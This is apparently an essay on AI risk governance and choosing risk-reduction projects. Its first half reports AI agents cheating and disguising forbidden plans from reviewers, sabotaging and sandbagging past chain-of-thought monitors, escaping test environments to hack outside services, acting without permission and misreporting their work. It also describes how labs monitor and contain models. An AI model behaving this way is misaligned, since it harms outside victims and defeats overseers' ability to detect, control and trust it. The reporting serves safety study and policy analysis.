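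They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing program. None of these became a reported result. The researchers caught them with a program that read the agents' written reasoning, where some agents had openly described what they were doing.

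### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers now read this chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Segerie recommended the practice in 2023 as an easier alternative to interpretability. He thought it about 60% likely that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to do much of the planning in words. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

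On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

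According to the same document, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good news if the monitors catch the same share of misbehaviour as before, which is now in doubt. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80. Then 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and was caught at the same rate, or that it misbehaved 100 times and was caught at half the rate. Other OpenAI tests also show improvement, but a capable model may recognise them as tests.

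OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it saw no sign of secret messages inside ordinary text. So there is no evidence that Astra conceals its plans from users without being told to. But those tests are the relevant ones, because a safeguard against deceptive AI has to work on a model that is trying to hide.

The model's design may be part of the cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra does some of its reasoning in repeated internal steps that never appear as words. Pachocki and several colleagues said the first report of this had caused undue alarm, since OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

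This strengthens the case for interpretability, because reading a model's chain of thought, the easier alternative, is getting worse as a way to audit it. OpenAI itself now says that developers need other methods too. Steering is one candidate, though it only partly worked on Sonnet 4.5. A developer could also keep the model's reasoning in words and accept a less efficient model. Researchers can measure how much efficiency would be lost, but only the companies, or governments that regulate them, can decide to accept the loss.

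## Have tests, company policies and laws changed what AI developers do?

Developers lose money when they accept a less efficient model or a later release, and much of AI governance tries to make them accept that loss when it matters. In theory, a test reveals that a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, a company policy or a law sets out what the developer must do, and the developer does it. In 2026 OpenAI restricted one model, cancelled the release of another and paused training more than once, so we can check whether these three steps happened in that order. Most of the evidence comes from the companies.

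### Astra's cyber rating

OpenAI defined a dangerous level of hacking ability well before it had a model that reached it. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates models in several fields, and the top rating is Critical. A model gets that rating in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
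- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with changes inside the company. Staff paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and monitors began checking everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

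By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found ways to attack both.

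OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. This resembles the structured access that one of Snodin's respondents had listed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could also mistakenly block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

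All three steps happened in order, but how much protection they gave is less clear. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts of that quality, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 60% with Astra and over 99% with Sol. OpenAI also has programs that block dangerous requests and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

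Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done without the framework. The company would probably have limited access somewhat anyway, since a customer using Astra to attack a hospital would badly hurt its business. The framework probably helped mainly because staff had agreed on a threshold before there was a finished product to sell. But OpenAI wrote that threshold and decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough.

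### Planned tests and accidents

Several of the other decisions in 2026 followed accidents.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What prompted the decision | Planned test or incident? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | A long-running model misbehaved in internal use | Incident | OpenAI paused access to it |
| 7 August | Astra's cyber results | Planned test | OpenAI paused some internal work and later limited access |
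| 18 August | Models attacked outside companies during a hacking test | Mainly an incident | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| 25 September | A research model reached the internet during training | Incident | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment results | Planned test | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| 30 November | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Anthropic delayed training its next model |

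OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. A model that works for longer has more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

The most serious incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July the models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In terms of Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula, the test was meant to measure a hazard, but it increased other people's exposure to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also reported incidents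 in which test versions of its models got into other organisations' platforms.

OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns a score for its results and learns to score higher) on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to both the July attack and Astra's early test results. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, attributes the two-week pause to the attack alone. The attack therefore seems to have been the main cause, though the tests probably helped keep the company's largest training run on hold until 28 August.

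After the pause, OpenAI tightened its rules and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol could use tools. Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity, a practical use of methods related to interpretability, and pass anything suspicious to programs that use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which suggests that the company wanted to do more than look careful.

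OpenAI also designed a test based on the July attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but if OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that attacks 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing them all without attacking. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested in some of them.

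### The September escape

On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, a research model meant to train offline got limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

This compares badly with the procedure OpenAI had described in August, under which staff were expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, the detection worked but staff acted about two hours late. Clearer authority to stop a run might prevent such a delay, but better detectors wouldn't.

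OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted eleven days at most. The July attack probably made this escape less serious, because without the monitoring that followed it, OpenAI might have noticed the escape much later or not at all.

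Outsiders have checked some of these defences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

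In this small set of cases, developers stopped training mainly because of accidents, while planned tests mostly affected who got a finished model and when. This is worrying for existential risk because a sufficiently capable model could do great damage before anyone considers releasing it. Developers can also learn from accidents only if the first serious one is survivable.

### The model that OpenAI held back

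The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which a planned test of a model's tendencies, rather than its abilities, changed a decision. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done.

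Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there was a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but an agent that persists through obstacles may also break rules that get in its way. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

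It is unclear whether OpenAI would have held back Astra 6.1 without a safety policy, but Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives reasons to think the decision was costly. It came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

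OpenAI might have delayed the same model for commercial reasons alone, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Safety and profit partly overlapped here. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that failed only a test of whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

The delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after its predecessor would have been released. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. It was the first model OpenAI had released that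 reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, so they don't show how much better the new model is than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI cancelled. The improvement may be large. But honest reporting was one of the two things on which GPT-6.1 fell short, and its replacement seems slightly worse at it than Astra. Thezvi thinks even similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects the tests to become more misleading with newer models.

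Findings from outside the company had less visible effect. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model's agents had created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had released the model 25 days earlier, and the institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model. GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

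### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic once made a firmer promise than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to add stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

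Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. This seemed to matter in August, when Anthropic published a 186-page report while OpenAI was pausing some of its training. Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

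In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run. This suggests that a promise isn't necessary, though we can't infer from one case how often companies would pause without one. A promise might still make a pause more likely, even if the company can withdraw it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would pause in 40% of dangerous situations without a promise and in 70% with one. If there is an even chance that it will withdraw the promise before a dangerous situation arises, the promise raises the chance of a pause from 40% to 55%.

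The real gain is probably smaller, because a company has the most reason to withdraw its promise to pause when it would have to keep it. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, but if they are close, its managers can argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead, and they may be right.

A company's promise can still be useful before anyone tests it. To keep it, the company has to decide what it would count as dangerous, hire people to look for it, and build safeguards in advance. Employees and journalists can compare the company's actions with its promise. When Anthropic changed its policy, everybody could see what it had removed. A company that had never made the pledge could have made the same decision without anyone noticing.

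OpenAI can revoke its framework just as easily, and the company said in August that it would revise the framework, which could make it stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any leading reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. If that standard became a rule, it would address the weakness in the 2026 record, because developers would have to make their argument before training rather than before release.

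### What the laws require

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. EU legislators wrote the rules, and independent experts then drafted a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine companies only since August 2026, so it had very little time to bring a case before December. It is unknown what developers would have done without the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing for dangerous abilities when the rules took effect, so the rules may have had more effect on companies that weren't doing so.

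California's SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener and endorsed by Anthropic, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives company promises some legal force, since a developer that ignores its published plan breaks the law. But a developer can still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

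OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the changes would require companies to monitor their leading models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The July and September incidents happened during development. The proposal would require OpenAI's competitors to do something it already does, which is a reason for some suspicion about its motives. But a requirement like this also spreads a safeguard to companies that wouldn't have adopted it by choice, as with DNA screening.

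State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the act sets up an office to oversee them. Its main requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, so the state can't penalize companies for breaking them before then. The act may have led companies to prepare early, but California's law already required much of the same work.

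Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject. Another state law changes what a developer does only if it requires more than California and New York do, or if Illinois officials enforce it more actively.

Jackson objects that no regulator had any part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks OpenAI decided correctly but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to the company, since it has strong financial reasons to release and its competitors may be less cautious. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Governments would need capable staff to do this well, and few people can turn research into workable rules.

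Others distrust the companies' support for regulation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, whose models anyone can download and run (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Rules that kept those competitors out would be worth a lot of money to both companies. Von Thun still believes that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

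The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that the best downloadable models are a little over four months behind the leading American ones. If so, a two-week pause would use up about a ninth of an American company's lead, and a five-month pause could use up all of it. A law that binds only American developers could therefore secure a few months of caution, but probably not several years unless other countries adopted something similar.

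### From a public letter to a delayed model

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, is a trial of whether public persuasion can achieve what tests and policies have not. It concerns how fast companies should build more powerful AI, which soon became a common theme in the companies' own statements. OpenAI titled its August announcement *Pacing model development*, and in September both Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined calls for slower development.

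There's no public evidence that either company would have acted differently without the letter. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month, and when OpenAI announced its pauses in August, it gave that attack and Astra's test results as its reasons and didn't mention the letter. Both chief executives had also been warning about AI for years. The letter may have given them a word for what they were already doing, or made it easier for each to slow down because the other seemed likely to do the same.

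The companies also did less than they endorsed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the September statements. A day later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described its training pauses and said that its safety requirements slow its releases. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, points out that his call didn't commit the company to stopping.

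Some of the pressure now comes from inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. The options under discussion included keeping future models internal or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic told the same outlet that keeping a model internal doesn't remove the risk. The July attack supports this, since it happened before any release.

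Governments have moved more slowly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei was still urging new guardrails at the end of November. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, until at least January. Of all the decisions in 2026, this comes closest to what a campaign for slower development would want, because it delays the creation of a more powerful model.

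The delay removes some risk if Anthropic's engineers spend those weeks on security that the next model needs, even if training later runs at full speed. But if they mostly wait and the company then buys more computing power to catch up, the same model could arrive on nearly the same date.

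## How do people search for concrete project ideas and discard the weak ones?

Only a few people at Anthropic could have delayed its training run. People without that kind of authority have to find projects they can carry out themselves, and they usually search in one of two ways. Some start from the catastrophe and work backwards, asking which events would have to happen first and which of those somebody could prevent with few resources. Others start from something they already have, such as a new tool, a rare skill or a politician who will listen.

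### Working backwards from a catastrophe

Reactor engineers draw their combinations of failures as a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joined by gates. Under an AND gate every event has to happen, while under an OR gate any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains a decisive advantage over people and uses it to do enormous harm. Six conditions all have to hold:

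1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI that is able to start.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Reliably blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent this catastrophe. Nobody can change the first, since it depends on what is possible at all. Barrett and Baum listed interventions for the second, third and fourth. Review boards could steer money away from dangerous projects, developers could restrict what an AI can reach, and funders could pay for research on safe goals. They also included enhancing human abilities, perhaps by linking brains to computers, so that people could keep up with an AI that improved slowly. That would block the third condition in principle, but the technology it needs may arrive too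 late.

OR gates are harder to block. The second condition has several routes, including an AI of new design, a computer copy of a human brain, and something nobody has thought of. If three routes each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, and closing one only reduces this to 51%. The brain copy, however, needs three steps: scanning a brain, converting the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Stopping any one of them closes that route. Someone who wants a cheap project should therefore look for events that every route requires.

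Barrett and Baum didn't know whether an AND gate or an OR gate belonged under the fourth condition, that the AI's goals are unsafe. Developers could build safety measures into an AI before starting it, or correct its goals while it improves. If either measure is enough on its own, the goals end up unsafe only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both are needed, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. If each measure has an independent 40% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 16% with the AND gate and 64% with the OR gate. Finding out which gate is correct might matter more than modestly improving either measure.

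They gave no probabilities of their own, and their tree leaves out other AI catastrophes, such as a person using AI to design a virus. But the tree does show people what to watch for. Containment failed in July 2026, for example, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, although those models were far from superintelligent.

### Three layers of defence

A simpler scheme works for any hazard. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The chance of extinction from a hazard is then:

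p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend asking which one people can halve most often.

Percentage points are a poor guide to this. In an invented case where c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%. Taking ten points off c reduces p to 0.5%, while taking ten points off g reduces it only to 0.8%. Taking ten points off e reduces p to zero, but is presumably much harder.

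For a large asteroid, g is close to 100%, because almost nothing could keep the damage local after impact. Money should therefore go to finding and deflecting asteroids, and to food supplies for survivors. For most hazards, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending substantially on all three layers, because the easy improvements in each one run out. That advice is for large budgets. A founder with $200,000 may never exhaust the easy improvements in one layer, so she can reasonably pick the layer where her money would reduce risk the most.

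Asking how a hazard would get through each layer also suggests projects. For example, terrorists could release an engineered virus, which would spread from person to person and reach remote places when people carried it there. Governments could restrict access to dangerous methods, detect outbreaks early, and keep some communities isolated. Beckstead has argued that purpose-built shelters would add little, because isolated peoples and submarine crews already exist. Some suggestions are practical, such as not keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

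The scheme doesn't help people choose between hazards, and it treats the layers as separate when they can interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

### Starting from what is available

A project idea can start from a tool or a skill. For example, the makers of far-ultraviolet lamps have few customers and unsteady demand, so a project could look for buyers outside hospitals, such as factory farms, to keep these companies in business and bring prices down before a pandemic. A lawyer who drafts bills for a living could offer to draft one on AI.

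Political openings can be worth more than either. A researcher at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that finds ideas for new charities and trains people to start them, thinks campaigners achieve most when "the political door is ajar". In the researcher's experience, raising a law's chance of passing from 15% to 40% is about as easy as raising it from 1% to 5%. If so, the same effort adds 25 percentage points in the first case and four in the second. The Nunn–Lugar experts had such an opening in 1991, and they could use it because they had already done the research.

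People may choose a project because it uses their skills, even if it does little to reduce the risk. They can check this quickly with a fault tree. If they can't point to an event in the tree that the project would block, the project probably won't help. Charity Entrepreneurship used both approaches in its search for health projects. Its staff first listed many ideas, then mapped the ways a pandemic could become a global catastrophe and looked for ideas that would help with several of them.

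### Three hundred ideas in a hundred hours

In 2023 Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities searched for projects it might help launch. It collected about 300 ideas, four fifths of them from outside the team. Three researchers scored the ideas against weighted criteria, spending about two minutes on each, and then asked one or two trusted people in each field about the best ones. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. After removing ideas that seemed too sensitive to publish, the team released a list of 20. The search took about 100 hours.

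The team published its list of 20 ideas with a guess that it had a 40% chance of dropping any given one after five to ten more hours of work, which was roughly the rate in its previous round. It could therefore expect about 12 to survive.

But the 40% covers only the ideas that reached the list. The team rejected most of the others after a couple of minutes' thought. Mistaken rejections are harder to notice than weak ideas that get through, because the weak ideas get a few more hours of research and nobody looks at the rejected ones again. The researchers did expect that some of the rejected ideas were much better than they had judged. They could have tested this by picking 20 rejected ideas at random and spending five hours on each, which would have doubled the hours spent on the search. If two had turned out well, the 270 or so ideas outside the top 30 would probably contain about 27 good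 ones, more than twice as many as the list.

Several of the "projects" were also meta-level work. Six of the 20 were recruitment or training:

- finding new alignment researchers
- training them
- bringing people into AI policy
- bringing people into research on AI governance
- helping capabilities researchers move to safety
- steering security specialists towards AI companies

Three of these six were among the five ideas the team liked best. The team had a decent reason to favour the security idea, since it believed top security specialists were scarce. It was less sure about new alignment researchers, because it didn't know whether existing organisations could grow fast enough to employ them. Other items on the list, such as prizes and services for independent researchers, also support other people's research. Technology for monitoring AI development, such as chips that help reveal who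 is training a large model, was probably the closest of the AI ideas to object-level work.

### One founding team

Ten months after asking the forum for object-level successes, Snodin published reflections on his own team's results. Between April and December 2023, Rethink Priorities had spent about two and a half years of staff time on starting AI projects.

| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
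| First list | About 300 |
| Seriously considered | 19 |
| Search for founders | 4 |
| Founding team found | 1 |

The founders were due to start a programme in January 2024, with about $65,000, to prepare university students for careers in American policy. The team had also been running its own AI advocacy project since June. Both projects came out of a search through 300 ideas and may have been good choices, but neither would have been the kind of example Snodin's sceptical friend wanted.

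The team then moved away from looking for outside founders. Funding was scarcer than the team had expected, and some funders doubted that the field needed more projects or that founders do well with other people's ideas. AI projects also needed people with good contacts and detailed knowledge of the risks, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs. And the team found fewer strong founders than it had hoped, though it ran only one full search and couldn't offer candidates much financial security.

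Snodin reports that most of the ideas needed far more work than the team had anticipated before anyone could be fairly confident in them. At least once, the team looked into an area quite thoroughly, believed there was a large gap, and then discovered that other groups were already working there. Many ideas needed only an existing organisation willing to take them on, rather than a new one.

He also came to doubt the scoring sheet. As he remembered it, the researchers knew little about each project when they scored it, and their scores were close to their first impressions. He thought it would have been better to find out what the leading people in AI safety believed and why, even at some risk of groupthink. That risk is real. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which included leading people in interpretability, spent much of 2024 improving a measure that it later abandoned.

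### What other searches found and missed

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* describes a slower kind of search, which normally takes six months. In 2022 the staff listed nearly 200 ideas, shortlisted six and recommended two. Both were campaigns, one for governments to pay drug companies a subscription for new antibiotics and the other for academic guidelines limiting research that could also help someone cause a pandemic.

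The staff had hoped to find projects that would both lower catastrophic risk and produce health benefits that a charity could measure along the way. Neither recommendation quite did, since the case for the antibiotics rests mostly on ordinary health and the case for the guidelines mostly on preventing catastrophes. This suggests that such projects are rare, but the staff also wanted ideas that suited a new charity. They were excited about developing rapid tests and protective equipment, which might well have had both advantages, but weren't sure they were the right people to start that work.

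More research didn't remove the guesswork. One estimate assumed that advocacy would raise the chance of Congress passing an antibiotics law from 7.5% to 20%. A commenter thought this was high and cited a lobbying estimate of 2.5 percentage points. A researcher at Charity Entrepreneurship replied that nearly half of the road-safety and food-fortification campaigns it had studied had succeeded, but admitted that the more cautious alternative of 7.5 points was guesswork. The person who made the lobbying estimate then explained that the 2.5 points was a rough illustration. The disagreement didn't change the recommendation, because the commenter thought the project would be cost-effective even if the effect were much smaller.

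Another commenter worried that cheap gene synthesis would let many more people build biological weapons. Charity Entrepreneurship answered that it hadn't looked into that risk and might have missed something. Ord had already called for universal DNA screening in 2020, with international rules if voluntary screening left gaps, as one of more than 50 proposals at the back of *The Precipice*. Charity Entrepreneurship's search and the 2022 list by Snyder-Beattie and Alley both left out this idea.

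Ord's list is less useful as a plan of work. Some entries are precise, such as raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. Others, such as developing a better understanding of the ethics of existential risk, have no obvious user and no end point. Ord was mainly suggesting what governments could fund, so a reader who wants to start a project has to work out which part of a proposal a small group could do.

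Rethink Priorities later commissioned Michael Dickens to survey AI safety for neglected projects. The summary of his report counts 34 areas and 77 organisations, but he says he properly reviewed only two of the areas in his three months: advocacy on existential risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He chose advocacy before listing any projects, partly because other people knew more about technical research. His survey therefore can't show that the best technical projects are worse than the ones he recommends.

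Dickens argues that the field neglects the work of turning research into policy, such as drafting bills and briefing officials. Quick estimates put its funding below 10% of what research receives, and a count based on LinkedIn profiles found three AI governance researchers for every advocate. These figures describe how the field divides its money and people now, but one more advocate might still add little, since a bill needs only a few writers. Dickens also has more specific evidence. Someone who had helped draft AI legislation told him that few people did this work and wished there were more, and he could name only three organisations doing it, one of them mostly defunct. That person could be mistaken, but their first-hand account is better evidence of a shortage than a funding ratio.

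### One idea through the filter

For each of his main ideas, Dickens gives a theory of change and names who is already working on it, which most lists of project ideas don't. Before spending much money, a founder should also be able to name a user, describe the first thing she will deliver, say what result would make her stop, explain how the project could do harm, and find out who else is doing it.

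The AI incidents database on Rethink Priorities' list is a good test case. The team wanted a complete public record of AI accidents with catastrophic potential, presented well enough to persuade people that the danger was real. It thought few such accidents had happened by 2023, but that somebody should start the record early.

| Question | Weak answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use it? | Policymakers and the public | A named engineer who designs safety tests at a smaller AI company |
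| What comes first? | A website | Ten incidents written up in the same format within six weeks |
| What result would end it? | Disappointing traffic | None of five named users changes a test or safeguard within three months |
| How could it do harm? | It only shares information | It could teach attackers a method, or make companies disclose less |
| Who else is doing it? | Nobody does exactly this | The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and officials who receive companies' reports |

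She should begin with the last question because it takes the least time to answer. If a day of emails has a 40% chance of showing that the project is unnecessary, and a 30-day pilot has a 50% chance of showing that it doesn't work, sending the emails first takes 19 days on average (1 + 0.6 × 30), while running the pilot first takes 30.5 (30 + 0.5 × 1).

Here the emails would probably change the project. Rethink Priorities knew about the two rival databases in 2023 and advised founders to check for a gap. Since then, reporting rules in California and the European Union have come into force, so officials will hold facts that no volunteer could collect. A new database will be incomplete unless officials publish those facts, in which case it will mainly add better presentation.

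A smaller project than the original database might survive scrutiny. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote a test based on what its models had done, but a company with a tenth of the staff may have nobody to do that. Short accounts of which safeguard failed, each with a test that other companies could run, would give an engineer at a company like that something to use right away. Two people at an existing organisation could write the first ten accounts. This would also be closer to object-level work than the original database, which was mostly meant to raise awareness.

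The founder should write down the stopping rule before she starts, since after three months of work she will be able to find reasons to continue. The rule has to be based on what users do, so an engineer who says the accounts are fascinating but changes nothing counts as a failure. If an engineer does change a test, the founder should ask whether the engineer would have written the same test from OpenAI's own description.

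### The most optimistic person decides

The founder's own judgement isn't enough to assess the possible harm. An account of how AI agents escaped could help somebody arrange another escape. Several groups may know the same details, including the developer, its outside reviewers and the victims, and any one of them can publish, even if most of the others think it is too dangerous.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this problem its name. It arises when any one of several people can act alone, even if all of them want to do good. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

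In their model, everybody makes an independent estimate of an action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the action is in fact harmful:

Chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people and p is the chance that any one of them mistakes the harmful action for a good one. If the true value is −1 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%.

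| People who could act alone | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

In the model, the highest estimate determines the decision, and the more people there are, the further that estimate is from the truth. This happens even though nobody is selfish and people are as likely to estimate too low as too high.

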